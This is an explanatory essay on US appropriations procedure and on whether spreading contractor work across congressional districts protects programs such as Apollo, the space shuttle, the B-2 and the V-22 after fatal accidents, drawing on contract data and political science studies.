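# How contractor networks and congressional districts protect programs after fatal disasters

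## How Congress pays for a large program and can end it

The United States buys its largest spacecraft and weapons from private companies with money that Congress approves each year. Some of these programs have continued after fatal accidents. A fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts in 1967, and Apollo landed men on the Moon two years later. Two space shuttle accidents killed fourteen people, and the shuttle flew again after each. Accidents involving the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane, had killed 65 people by July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025). Sampson's *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps accepted its last new Osprey in July 2026 and intends to fly the type through 2055.

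A common explanation for why a large program survives a fatal disaster is that its contractors place work in many congressional districts, and legislators from those districts then defend it to protect local jobs. But a program could also survive because of rivalry with a foreign power, a president who wants it, the billions already spent, or the lack of anything else that can do the job. To tell these causes apart, it helps to know who has to act for a program to stop, which depends on the details of how Congress handles money.

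### Legislators, contractors and committees

A bill becomes law when both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Each of the 435 House districts, which have roughly 760,000 people each, elects one representative every two years. Each state elects two senators, who serve six-year terms. A factory's workers therefore help elect one representative and two senators, and a program with factories in forty states gives eighty senators at least some reason to care about it.

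The government rarely builds the hardware itself. It signs a contract with a prime contractor, the company responsible for all or a major part of the product, which pays subcontractors to make the pieces. Many subcontractors hire subcontractors of their own. *Why we have the SLS* (Dreier, 2022), a study of the politics behind NASA's Space Launch System, reports that the five prime contractors for that Moon rocket and its capsule have more than 3,800 suppliers, in all 50 states and Puerto Rico. But a few states, such as Alabama and Florida, get most of the money.

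Committees make most of the decisions about a bill. The House and the Senate each have an Appropriations Committee with 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts one spending bill a year (Saturno and Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*, 2023). The Defense subcommittees handle most weapons funding, and the Commerce, Justice and Science subcommittees handle NASA's. Other committees, such as the two Armed Services Committees, write policy for the same programs.

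A legislator whose voters depend on a program has good reason to seek a seat on one of these committees. Dreier, chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, observes that nearly every legislator with a NASA center in their state or district sits on a committee that sets the agency's policy or funding. If a dozen well-placed legislators can keep a program in the bill, suppliers in the other forty states may add little protection, which would weaken the geographic explanation.

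### Two kinds of law and a yearly deadline

Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through appropriations that Congress makes by law. Congress divides this work between two kinds of law, as *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains. An authorization creates or continues a program and sets its rules. It may also name a sum that Congress could provide later, but it provides no money itself. An appropriation lets an agency commit and pay out definite amounts for stated purposes, usually within a single fiscal year (1 October to 30 September).

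Congress is supposed to authorize a program before appropriating money for it. The House wrote that principle into its rules in 1837, and the Senate did so in 1850. It is still a rule of the two chambers, not a constitutional requirement, and an agency can legally spend money that Congress appropriates for a program whose authorization has expired. Congress may also give an authorized program less than the authorized amount, or nothing, and the agency generally cannot make up the difference from its other accounts. A program therefore cannot last long without appropriations, even if it is still authorized.

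The yearly process begins with the president's budget request, due on the first Monday in February. The subcommittees hold hearings, take requests from other members, and draft and amend their bills, which then go to the full committee and to the floor of each chamber. The bills mostly give lump sums for broad accounts. Committee members explain what they want done with the money in a report, which is not law but which agencies tend to follow.

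Congress decides what to buy one year at a time, but an aircraft or a rocket takes many years to develop, and the Pentagon plans its spending five years at a time. In *Defense Power Games*, Spinney (1990), a Pentagon analyst, wrote that each year legislators change hundreds of lines in the first year of the plan, which forces planners to push the rest of what they want further into the future.

Legally, therefore, a program needs new money every year and ends if Congress does nothing, with two qualifications.

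A program that received no new appropriation would run down over months or years. Congress makes some appropriations available for several years, or until the agency has spent them. Even after a one-year appropriation expires, the agency has five more years to pay bills on commitments it made before then.

Congress seldom votes on a program by itself. When the 12 annual spending bills are late, legislators pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. The government was operating under one in early December 2026. The House had cleared it on 1 September, and it was due to expire on 11 December, according to Smith (2026) in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its own bills only on 16 November. By the end of that month neither chamber had finished the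 annual bills, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, judged another stopgap the most likely outcome. Funding had already lapsed twice that year, and the second lapse, at the Department of Homeland Security, lasted from 14 February to 30 April.

A stopgap spending bill continues funding for a program and nearly everything else the government does, unless the negotiators write in an exception. So although a program's funding legally lapses unless Congress renews it, in practice it usually continues unless Congress acts to end it. Opponents have to get the program removed from a bill that many other people need to pass, while supporters only have to block the removal.

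Members of Congress outside the Appropriations Committees have few chances to try to end a program. Since 2017 the House has debated its regular spending bills under rules that allow only amendments the Rules Committee has approved in advance, so an amendment to stop a particular weapon needs that committee's approval to get a vote. Each amendment usually gets ten minutes of debate.

### Who can end a program

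A military service, the secretary of defense or the head of NASA can start a cancellation by leaving a program out of the next plan. The president can also start one by requesting no money for the program, or only enough to wind it down. Congress can restore the money in either case, and it can also give a program more than was requested. Dreier shows that Congress gave the Space Launch System more than NASA had asked for in every year from 2012 to 2022, about $3.7 billion extra in total.

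Congress can start a cancellation itself by leaving the program out of the spending bill. It can also forbid an agency to spend anything on the program, even if an older law requires the activity.

A president generally cannot refuse to spend money that Congress has provided. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president propose cancelling the money, which is called a rescission, and withhold it for 45 days while Congress is in session. *Impoundment Control Act*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains that the president must then release the money unless Congress has passed a law agreeing to the cut. The head of GAO can sue if the money is still withheld. Presidents have rarely won cuts this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) counts the law of July 2025, which cancelled $9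 billion of the $9.4 billion that President Trump had proposed to cut, as the first success since 1992.

The pocket rescission is a newer and more contentious method. The president sends Congress the proposal when fewer than 45 days remain before the money expires, withholds the money for the rest of that time, and lets it lapse whether or not Congress agrees. Trump did this in August 2025 with nearly $5 billion of foreign aid. GAO holds that the act does not permit it, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion while the dispute continued. According to press reports collected in fedbudgetguy's *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, the administration used the tactic again in September 2026. Several states and other parties have sued.

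Pocket rescission works only in the last weeks before an appropriation expires, so a large weapon program whose money stays available for several years is presumably less exposed than a one-year grant. But the geographic explanation depends on presidents spending what Congress appropriates. If they stop doing so, support in Congress will protect programs less.

The last stage of a cancellation, whoever starts it, is ending the contracts. A standard clause lets the government end a contract for its own convenience. The government then pays the prime contractor for the work done and for reasonable costs of closing down, and the prime contractor settles with its subcontractors. Cancelling late can therefore save much less than the unspent part of the budget. This is one reason, separate from any district's interest, that money already spent tends to protect a program.

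### Political engineering, constituencies and two kinds of survival

Political engineering means placing contracts in many congressional districts so that a program becomes hard to cut or cancel. Spinney described it as "spreading dollars, jobs, and profits to as many important congressional districts as possible", and thought its purpose was to make voters depend on the money before a weapon's true cost became known. The term implies intent, which a map of suppliers cannot establish, since a prime contractor may buy its bearings in Ohio because a firm there makes the best ones. The motive matters less here than the effect, because work spread for ordinary commercial reasons could protect a program just as well.

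A program's constituency consists of the people and firms whose income depends on it, and the legislators who answer to them. How hard a constituency fights probably depends on local reliance, meaning how much of a district's economy depends on the program or industry, as well as on the number of dollars. Suppose two districts each have a plant with 1,500 jobs on the same missile, under contracts of the same size. In a big suburb with a varied economy, a machinist who loses that job can look for another across town. The representative of a remote district has far more to lose, because the plant may be the largest private employer within an hour's drive.

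In a 2014 interview for UW Today, *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State*, the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe argued that districts with less diverse economies rely disproportionately on the defense money they receive. She said earlier researchers had missed the political effect because they did not account for this.

Program survival, in which the same vehicle or weapon continues, differs from work survival, in which the same contractors and workers keep getting paid, perhaps for a successor. In 2010 the Obama administration proposed dropping Constellation, NASA's plan for a return to the Moon, while the shuttle was nearing retirement. Congress kept Constellation's capsule and its heavy rocket, which became the Space Launch System, and directed NASA to build on the existing shuttle and Constellation contracts. Both programs ended, but much of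 the work continued, and Dreier calls the new rocket "the modern implementation of the Space Shuttle workforce". A program can also outlast its production work. The Pentagon has scheduled the V-22's production line to close in fiscal year 2028, but the aircraft will keep flying for decades.

### Three links to test

The geographic explanation is a chain with three links:

1. The work on large programs does in fact reach many districts.
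2. Legislators vote to protect the money that reaches their own district or state.
3. Those votes decide what happens to a program after it has killed people.

Contract records show what the government pays prime contractors and where those companies do the work. Subcontracts are harder to trace, and the agencies and companies that publish supplier maps have an interest in making the spread look wide. The size of each share matters as much as the number of places. *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets* (Thorpe, 2016) reports that military suppliers are in all 50 states and most counties, but that a disproportionate share of the contracts goes to the South, the West and sparsely populated areas outside cities.

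To study whether local contracts influence legislators' votes, researchers can compare the contracts in each district with roll-call votes, which record each member's choice by name. If the two match, contracts may have won a representative's support, companies may have sent work to representatives who already supported them, or a district full of defense workers may have elected someone who would favor a strong military anyway. Since Congress approves most money in very large bills, a vote for one is weak evidence of support for any single program in it. Thorpe told UW Today that hundreds of case studies show legislators fighting for weapons built at home, while most statistical research finds no systematic effect of local defense money on their support for military spending. Both findings could be right if members lobby hard for their own program and vote on total military spending for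 other reasons.

Testing whether votes in Congress decide a program's fate after a disaster requires checking, for the months after each accident, whether a president or a department proposed cancellation, whether Congress voted on it, and what else could have done the program's job. Programs that had suppliers in many states but were canceled anyway are a useful comparison, because almost any explanation would look good in a study of survivors alone. Cases in which nobody proposed cancellation are hard to interpret. Officials may have kept quiet because they knew they would lose in Congress or because they wanted the program to continue, and the voting record would look the same. Internal budget drafts and later accounts by the people involved are about the only evidence that can distinguish these motives.

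## Why spreading the work should win votes, and when it should not

One argument that contracts protect a program is that the people who receive the money notice it more than the taxpayers who provide it. When a company wins an order for rocket valves, the machinists it hires know where their wages come from, and so does the owner of the diner across the road. Taxpayers all over the country pay a few cents or dollars each for the valves. The machinists therefore have a reason to call their representative in support of the program, while hardly anyone has a reason to call and complain. Economists call this pattern concentrated benefits and dispersed costs. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, a blog history of the phrase, notes that political scientists trace the idea to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 book on the Smoot-Hawley tariff, a law that raised duties on imports.

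Cancellation tilts the balance further. The workers who would lose their jobs know who they are, but no household would get a check for the savings, and Congress may well spend the money on something else.

A survey experiment in *Foreign Policy as Pork-barrel Spending* (Heinrich and Peterson, 2020) gives this step some support. Heinrich and Peterson told Americans about a change in foreign aid spending that would either bring money to a city or take it away, and randomly chose either the nearest large city in the respondent's own state or a populous one elsewhere. Respondents supported extra aid more when their own area gained, and opposed cuts more, by a comparable amount, when it lost. The experiment therefore does not show that people mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain, but the contractor argument requires only that voters care more about a local loss than about a small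 national saving.

Heinrich and Peterson also found that respondents felt warmer toward a senator who had tried and failed to stop a local cut. A legislator can therefore gain support by publicly defending a program even if the defense fails, so speeches and press releases are poor evidence of influence.

### Front loading and political engineering

Spinney thought the Pentagon exploited this imbalance in two steps. The first is front loading, which means starting a program with a small sum while understating its later cost. The second is political engineering, which keeps the program funded once the real cost appears.

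The F-15 fighter program missed its production and cost targets. The Pentagon planned to buy 390 aircraft from 1983 to 1987, with yearly production rising from 42 to 96 and the cost of each falling by 26 percent after inflation. Congress paid for 207. In 1987 the factory was still building 42 a year, and each cost 4 percent more than in 1983. The Pentagon still wanted the other 183, so it moved them into later years.

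Spinney also argued that the two practices favor complicated weapons. A complicated design is harder to price, so its sponsors can more easily underestimate the cost, and it needs more subcontractors, so they have more work to hand out. If he is right, the programs with the widest political protection will tend to have the most parts that can fail.

Some of the people involved talked openly about the strategy. In December 1982, Navy Secretary John Lehman said it was "too late" to stop the expansion to a 600-ship fleet because "we front-loaded the budget". Spinney adds that Lehman soon turned out to be wrong. The Reagan administration's plan assumed a defense budget of $401 billion by 1987, but Congress provided $286 billion.

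The B-2 bomber also fits the theory poorly. In July 1989, when some members of Congress were trying to cancel it, its prime contractor, Northrop, released figures showing work in 383 of the 435 House districts. A year later the House refused to pay for any more B-2s in the coming fiscal year, and the Senate halved the administration's request, though production of the 15 already funded went on. The end of the Cold War was weakening the military case for the bomber, so the contracts may still have won some votes, but having suppliers in almost nine out of ten districts did not guarantee a majority.

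Lehman's fleet and the B-2 are reasons to claim only that spreading the work improves a program's chances. *Sleepwalking into Nuclear Arms Race with Russia*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), makes the stronger claim that subcontracts in hundreds of districts guarantee that the plan to replace America's nuclear weapons will become unstoppable.

### A $3 billion program in 435 districts

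Suppose a program costs $3 billion, all of it paid to contractors, and the 435 House districts share the tax bill equally. Each district then pays about $6.9 million, or roughly $9 per resident.

If the contractors put $50 million of work into each of 60 districts, those districts gain $43.1 million each, and the other 375 lose $6.9 million each. If legislators voted on those gains and losses alone, they would defeat the program by 375 to 60. If the contractors instead put $10 million into each of 300 districts, those districts gain $3.1 million each, and the other 135 lose. A majority of the full House is 218, so the program would pass easily. The program and its price are the same in both versions, and in each the winners' total gains equal the losers' total losses.

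The 60-district version resembles a problem Congress faced before the Civil War. Wallis and Weingast (2005), in *Equilibrium Impotence*, ask why the federal government spent only about $60 million on transport improvements between 1790 and 1860, when state and local governments spent more than $450 million. They argue that a canal helps the places along its route while taxpayers everywhere pay for it, so most members of Congress had reason to vote no. The budget seldom had room for enough other big projects to win their support. Congress did pay for lighthouses and harbor dredging, which it could scatter along every coast and river. A bomber is as expensive as a canal, but a contractor can divide the work of building it among many districts, so politically it is more like the lighthouses.

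The same arithmetic can make a program too big. A district that receives the whole benefit of an extra dollar of local spending pays about a quarter of a cent of it in tax, so its representative wants more spending than is worthwhile for the country. This is usually called the law of 1/n, where n is the number of districts. *The Law of 1/n Revisited* (Crowley 2019) describes the results of testing it as mixed.

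The example's biggest simplification is that it counts contract money as pure gain. A district with a $10 million contract has to do $10 million worth of work for it. Some of the money goes straight out again to pay for materials, and some of the workers would have had other jobs. Suppose that only a third of the contract is a real gain to the district:

| How contractors divide $3 billion | Net result per contract district if all the money is gain | Net result if one-third is gain |
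|---|---|---|
| $50 million in each of 60 districts | $43.1 million ahead | $9.8 million ahead |
| $10 million in each of 300 districts | $3.1 million ahead | $3.6 million behind |

The 300-district majority is gone, but the 60 big winners still come out ahead. In general, a district gains only if its real benefit exceeds 1/435 of the cost, so the number of winners can't exceed 435 times the share of contract money that is real gain. If that share is below half, no division of the work can make a majority of districts better off.

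High-income districts also pay far more in taxes than poor ones, so a contract is worth more to a poor district, even before allowing for local reliance on the work. The address on a contract does not show where the money ends up. *Subcontracting in Federal Spending* (Park, Zhou and Zubairy, 2025) found that subcontracts move a substantial share of defense spending out of the regions that hold the prime contracts.

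The example also leaves out any value the program has beyond its jobs. A legislator with no local contract may still vote for a missile that protects the whole country. Legislators trade votes too, so the 60 winners may get their program by backing a dam or a shipyard somewhere else. Congress funds most programs in large bills, so that trade may need no separate vote.

### Breadth against intensity

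Voters don't make calculations like these, and legislators may not either. If people notice the factory and ignore the $9 in tax, a $10 million contract could win a representative's support even though the district loses on balance. The journalist James Fallows took that view in a 2015 *Atlantic* article, quoted in *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States*. He wrote that a $10 million parts contract in one district wins one representative's support, two $5 million contracts in two districts are "twice as good", and three $3 million contracts are better still.

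Orders can become too small to matter, which limits that reasoning. Taken to its end, it would have contractors give every district a $7 million order. If, for illustration, $200,000 of contract money supports one job for a year, a $10 million contract supports 50 jobs for that year. In a district where 380,000 people work, that is one worker in 7,600, and the representative may never hear about them. If it takes 100 jobs to get a legislator's attention, a contract has to be worth $20 million, and a $3 billion program can reach at most 150 districts.

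*Samuelson Meets Federalism* (Brueckner, Craig and Lee, 2019) uses a formal model to derive a limit to spreading the work. In the model, a government agency wants the largest possible program and decides how many states will share the work. A state with a larger share of the production wants a larger program, so the agency includes only as many states as it needs for a majority. Wallis and Weingast give a reason to go beyond a bare majority, because a legislator who can't be sure of ending up in the winning group will prefer a deal that includes everyone.

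Actual spending doesn't closely match either account. Brueckner and colleagues studied 2,627 federal grant programs from 1983 to 2010 and found that grants were much more concentrated than their model implied, with the average program reaching only about half the states. They suggest that powerful committee chairs may be steering money home.

They also found that programs that spread money more widely tended to be larger. A 1 percent fall in an index of concentration across states was associated with 1.28 percent more spending on the program. But a program that adds states will usually grow for that reason alone, and the effect shrank by about two-thirds when the economists accounted for the number of states receiving money. The remaining effect is consistent with the political argument, but the data cover grants rather than aircraft or rockets, and they cannot establish whether the spread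 or the money came first.

Instead of spreading work widely, a program can rely on a few legislators who care a great deal about it. In *The American Warfare State*, Thorpe identifies them as members from places that depend heavily on the military industry. Such a group can't win a House vote by itself, but before a vote it can find money in subcommittee, trade favors and keep a hostile amendment off the floor.

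A contractor can combine the two. It could put $100 million into each of 20 districts and $5 million into each of 200 more, which also adds up to $3 billion. Each of the 200 loses on the simple accounting, since it pays $6.9 million in tax and gets $5 million back. But 220 members can name a local supplier, and 20 of them have a plant worth fighting for. The smaller contracts mainly give members a reason not to join the opposition. Work on the Space Launch System is distributed roughly this way.

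### Foreign aid as a test of breadth

Foreign aid is a test case for benefits that are spread widely but have little intensity behind them. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) hired American firms and nonprofit groups to do much of its work abroad. In the 1990s it advertised its "direct economic benefits" to "almost every state in the Union" and published state-by-state figures on its website.

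Fleck and Kilby (2001) explain in *Foreign Aid and Domestic Politics* that an agency using contracts to win votes has to pass over the best contractor and hire a less qualified one in a politically useful district. If this raises the agency's budget by 20 percent but lowers the value of each dollar spent by 20 percent, the agency delivers 1.2 × 0.8, or 96 percent, of the good it did before. The trade is worthwhile only if legislators respond strongly to contracts. In an aircraft or spacecraft, the same trade would mean a weaker supplier making a part that keeps the crew alive, although Fleck and Kilby did not study hardware.

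They tested the idea on House votes on foreign aid in the 1995–96 Congress, with data on more than 1,000 contractors and 3,000 contracts. At first sight, money and votes seemed to be correlated. Democrats were five times as likely as Republicans to vote for aid, and their districts received twice as much USAID spending. Republicans on the foreign operations appropriations subcommittee were three times as likely to support aid as other Republicans, and got three times the money.

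Most of that pattern disappeared when Fleck and Kilby accounted for other factors. Once they allowed for how qualified each district's contractors were, a representative's position on aid made little difference to the contracts the district received. Once they allowed for party, ideology and the character of the district, contracts had little influence on votes. The exception was Republicans from the Washington suburbs, whose districts received a great deal of contract money and who voted for aid far more often than typical Republicans. Fleck and Kilby concluded that USAID had no reason to steer contracts for political effect, since doing so would not have won votes.

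A district with a consulting firm or a university contract depends much less on USAID than a factory town depends on the missile it builds, so this result is weak evidence about large plants. It is evidence against the idea that spreading small amounts of money across many districts is enough, and the Washington exception fits the argument about intensity. Residents there may also have favored aid for other reasons, since many of them work in government.

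Kim (2024) proposes that aid contractors build support by lobbying, which includes telling legislators how much money reaches their districts. A study of contract money alone could miss this mechanism. The lobbying did not rally the majority party in 2025. Roll Call's *Sen. Andy Kim, former USAID intern, reflects on seismic shifts* (2025) reported that congressional Republicans had mostly stayed silent about the Trump administration's foreign aid cuts or defended them.

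### Other explanations, and what each predicts after a fatal accident

After a fatal accident, a program's suppliers are still in the same districts. The accident changes what the public knows about the danger and adds delays and repair costs. Much of the repair money goes to the same contractors, so the local stake in the program can even grow for a while. If contracts protect the program, we should expect legislators from the most dependent districts to lead its defense and to press for the work to continue even if the vehicle is retired.

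Several other explanations also predict survival, but they differ in what should make the support weaken.

| Explanation | What it predicts after a fatal accident | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Local contracts | Legislators from dependent districts lead the defense, and Congress restores money that a president tries to cut | Those legislators behave like colleagues with similar politics and no local work |
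| Foreign rivalry | Support follows the rival's efforts and fades when the rival drops out | The program keeps its money long after the rivalry ends |
| Presidential backing | The president's choice settles the matter, and a new president can reverse it | Congress continues a program that the president wants to end |
| Money already spent | Programs close to completion survive, and young ones are at risk | Congress ends a nearly finished program or saves one that has barely begun |
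| No substitute | The program lasts until something else can do the job | It continues beside a cheaper replacement that works |
| Ideology | Members who favor military or space spending support it wherever the factories are | Habitual opponents of such spending support it when their own districts have plants |

Money already spent can protect a program for a good reason or a bad one. If a program has used $8 billion of a planned $10 billion, finishing it costs $2 billion, which may be a good deal if the alternative costs $5 billion. But a legislator who wants to finish it only to avoid wasting the $8 billion is making a mistake, because that money is gone whether or not the program continues. Spinney's argument complicates the comparison. By the time a front-loaded aircraft is flying and can kill its crew, the Pentagon has spent billions and the subcontractors have hired their workers, so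 the protection from past spending and the protection from jobs grow together.

Presidential backing is also hard to separate from geography, because presidents have local interests too. Stratmann and Wojnilower, economists at George Mason University, found that presidents try to use local spending to influence presidential and congressional elections, but not legislators' votes. A president might therefore protect a program with factories in a closely contested state without any pressure from Congress. The contracts would then have saved the program, but not in the way Spinney described.

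Support in Congress may also cause a program's work to spread. A program that Congress already likes gets more money and lasts longer, so it gains more suppliers, and a map drawn twenty years later will show a wide network that is mostly a result of that support. Research on the law of 1/n, which links larger legislatures to larger budgets, faces a similar problem. *Spatially Targeted Government Spending and Heterogeneous Constituent Cost Shares* (2009) points out that places that prefer more government spending may also choose to have more elected officials, so the link need not be causal. For a weapon or a spacecraft, the useful map dates from before the accident, and ideally from before the program had secured its support.

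One cancelled program with suppliers in forty states would refute the claim that spreading the work guarantees survival. The claim that it improves the odds is harder to refute, because fatal accidents in large programs are rare and no two programs are alike. That claim would be much weaker if widely spread programs ended after accidents about as often as similar programs with few suppliers, or if legislators with large local plants regularly stayed quiet when a cancellation was being considered. The strongest evidence for it would be a program that survived after the president had tried to end it, the foreign rival had faded and a cheaper substitute was ready.

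## Where the contract money went

Contractors usually count states and districts to show how widely a program's work is spread. In 1989 Northrop defended the B-2 by saying that work on it reached 46 states and 383 House districts. Lockheed Martin publishes a state-by-state map of work on its F-35 fighter, which it needs Congress to keep buying. NASA advertises that people in all 50 states work on its return to the Moon. Dreier reports 3,800 suppliers for the Space Launch System and its capsule, which would be almost nine per House district if they were spread evenly.

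A count like this gives a machine shop that sold one batch of brackets the same weight as the plant that assembles the aircraft. It also leaves out how much each place relies on the work. A company that sells fasteners to a dozen aircraft makers appears on the map even if losing the order would barely affect it. The companies that draw these maps have little reason to put a dollar amount beside each dot.

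During the 1993 House debate on whether to cancel NASA's space station, one member said that station contracts in New York were worth $19.38 million and provided 153 jobs. New York had 31 representatives at the time, so that was an average of about five jobs per district. On a map of states with station work, New York would have had the same shading as Alabama, where Boeing was building the station's modules.

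### NASA's dollars by state

Apollo had a larger network than any of these programs. At its peak about 400,000 people worked on it, most of them for some 20,000 companies and 200 universities. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a NASA history, puts the number of contractor employees at 36,500 in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000. Between 80 and 90 percent of NASA's budget in the 1960s went to contracts, and the proportion was higher for Apollo. Lambright writes in *Managing America to the Moon* that James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, often said that 90 to 95 percent of the work went outside the government.

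*NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) lists $22.7 billion of NASA prime contracts by state for fiscal years 1961 to 1968. Every state received some of the money, but California received 43.7 percent, and the top six states together received more than three-quarters. The bottom 16 states shared $44 million, or 0.2 percent of the total, and North Dakota received $321,000 of that.

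The number of contracts, like the number of states, is a poor guide to where the money went. From fiscal 1960 to 1968, small businesses accounted for 64 percent of NASA's contract actions with companies (new awards and changes to old ones) but only 7 percent of the money. NASA's *Finances and Procurement* shows much the same pattern for the shuttle years, from 1979 to 1988. Small firms accounted for 59 percent of all actions and 7.9 percent of their value, while the top 50 contractors received between 82 and 86 percent of the money.

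The list of big recipients changed a good deal between the two programs:

| State | Share of NASA prime contract money, fiscal 1961–68 | Share in fiscal 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 43.7% | 30.4% |
| New York | 10.0% | 0.9% |
| Louisiana | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| Alabama | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Florida | 5.7% | 14.7% |
| Texas | 4.7% | 10.6% |
| Missouri | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| Maryland | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| Utah | under 0.1% | 4.8% |

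Most of the biggest changes follow particular pieces of hardware. Grumman built Apollo's lunar lander on Long Island, and New York's share reached 14.1 percent in fiscal 1967. McDonnell built the Mercury and Gemini capsules in St. Louis, and Missouri received $272 million in fiscal 1964 but only $11 million four years later, after both programs had ended. Utah had almost no NASA money until Thiokol began making the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters at Brigham City. In fiscal 1986 the state's contracts totaled $317 million and Thiokol's awards totaled $320 million, so Utah's interest in the shuttle was almost entirely Thiokol.

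In January 1986 a joint in one of those boosters failed, destroying the shuttle *Challenger* and killing its seven crew members. Thiokol's NASA awards fell from $334 million in fiscal 1985 to $286 million in fiscal 1987, then rose to $423 million in fiscal 1988. Awards to Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiters, rose from $1.35 billion in 1985 to $1.71 billion in 1988, partly because Congress paid for a replacement orbiter. Without adjusting for inflation, each company's awards grew about 27 percent over those three years, while the total for all companies grew about 9 percent. The two firms closest to the failed vehicle therefore received a larger share of the money than before the accident.

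The tables for the 1960s leave out contracts that NASA placed through other government agencies, about an eighth of its procurement. The Army Corps of Engineers managed much of NASA's construction, which probably explains why Mississippi is listed with only $15 million over eight years even though NASA was building a huge rocket test site there. The tables also omit NASA's contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, worth about $1.6 billion. The southern states and California both received more than their listed shares suggest.

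### Following the subcontracts

The more serious gap is that these tables count the whole value of a contract in the place where the prime contractor did the work. Surveys from 1957 to 1963 found that defense contractors normally passed about half of their work to subcontractors. If NASA's contractors did something similar, the money reached more places than the agency's figures show.

Contract money was hard to trace until the government began collecting records of subcontracts. Since 2011, federal rules have broadly required prime contractors to report their subcontracts, including the amount, place of work and associated prime contract. Park and colleagues linked about 1.4 million reported Pentagon subcontracts to their prime contracts, then matched the companies to a commercial database of business locations to find their size and industry.

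One of their examples is an $88 million contract that Boeing won in 2016 to make airframe parts in St. Louis. Boeing paid $21.9 million of it, about a quarter, to subcontractors. The ten largest subcontractors were in eight states other than Missouri, with three in Kansas. The largest order, almost $6 million, went to a company in Huntsville, Alabama, and the tenth-largest, $385,000, went to one in Wichita. If $200,000 supports one job for a year, as in the earlier illustration, the Huntsville order would have supported about 30 jobs for a year and the Wichita order about two. Boeing could truthfully have listed nine states on a map of this contract, even though it kept about three-quarters of the money.

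The overall figures show much more movement. In 90 percent of the subcontracts the two companies were in different counties, and in 71 percent they were in different states. These subcontracts accounted for 94 and 78 percent of the dollars. Some firms work away from their listed address, and when Park and colleagues used the place of work instead, 64 percent of subcontracts crossed a state line. The state figures matter more for politics because crossing a state line always brings in a new representative and two new senators. Crossing a county line may or may not bring in a new representative, since Los Angeles County contains many House districts and some rural districts contain dozens of counties.

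In 2019 the money leaving prime contractors' counties this way equaled about 40 percent of all Pentagon prime contract spending. Total subcontracting had grown to about 20 percent of prime contract spending by 2017, then jumped to a peak of about 55 percent during the next four years before falling back. The jump came mostly from aircraft, missile and shipbuilding contracts, and from larger subcontracts rather than more of them. The extra money therefore mainly increased the financial stake of places that already had work.

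This is good evidence for the first link in the chain, at least for defense since 2011. It also weakens the idea that a subcontract wins as much loyalty as a prime contract. Park and colleagues found that a county gained substantially fewer jobs and less pay from a dollar of subcontracts than from a dollar of prime contracts. Firms with at least 50 employees took 62 percent of the subcontract money. The kinds of firms that win subcontracts explain only 30 to 40 percent of the difference in jobs. Park and colleagues think another reason is that subcontracts are less stable. A company that expects to lose the order next year has less reason to hire. If jobs win a legislator's support, a map of subcontractors overstates that support even when it includes dollar amounts.

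The reporting rules cover only companies that deal directly with the prime contractor, so the money spreads more widely than the records show. The records also start too late to cover Apollo, the early shuttle or the B-2 fight of 1989. A rough calculation suggests how far off the 1960s state figures could be. Suppose NASA's contractors passed on half of their money, and 78 percent of that left the state, as in the recent defense data. Then 39 percent of each state's prime contract money would have gone elsewhere, and California's share would have dropped from 43.7 percent to about 27 percent, before counting orders from other states. The rest of the country would have had a larger stake in Apollo than NASA's tables suggest, though California would probably still have had the largest of any state.

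### Did anyone plan it for votes?

The evidence of intent is unusually direct for Apollo. Before President Kennedy announced the Moon goal in May 1961, Webb warned Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, that a Moon landing would need backing from politicians for the whole decade. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes Webb using the program's money to build a "powerful and vocal" constituency for NASA.

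By the end of 1961 NASA had given the three stages of the Saturn rocket to Boeing, North American and Douglas, the spacecraft to North American and the guidance system to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had also decided to put its new Manned Spacecraft Center near Houston, the home of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House appropriations subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. Lambright judges that all these decisions were justifiable on technical grounds, but that they also built support among legislators in several regions, and that this was one of the aims of NASA's leaders.

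In 1963 Kennedy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might cooperate in space, and NASA's critics in Congress used the suggestion to attack its budget. Webb worked closely with Thomas, a committee chairman with a new space center at home, to defend it. With Thomas's help, NASA got more money than the year before, but the increase was substantially smaller than the agency had requested.

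The center's job was to manage companies elsewhere, so most of its contract money went outside Texas. In fiscal 1981 the center, by then renamed the Johnson Space Center, awarded contracts worth $1.63 billion, about 30 percent of NASA's total. All NASA contracts in Texas that year came to $384 million, so less than a quarter of the center's contract money could have stayed in the state. Houston also got a large, permanent government workplace, which does not appear in a table of contract awards. That workplace may matter more to a representative than the local contracts.

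NASA's choices of companies look less political. Fiscal 1961 ended about five weeks after Kennedy's announcement, so that year's contracts roughly show where the work was before Apollo. California already had 39.1 percent, because much of the aircraft and missile industry was there. Its share rose to 50.4 percent in fiscal 1963, while its dollars went from $149 million to $1.1 billion. An agency mainly interested in winning votes would presumably have used the new money to bring in other states. California's share fell to 37.7 percent by fiscal 1968, when the big development contracts were winding down and launch operations were growing in Florida. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* concludes that contracting the work out was good politics, but also nearly the only way to use the skills companies and universities already had.

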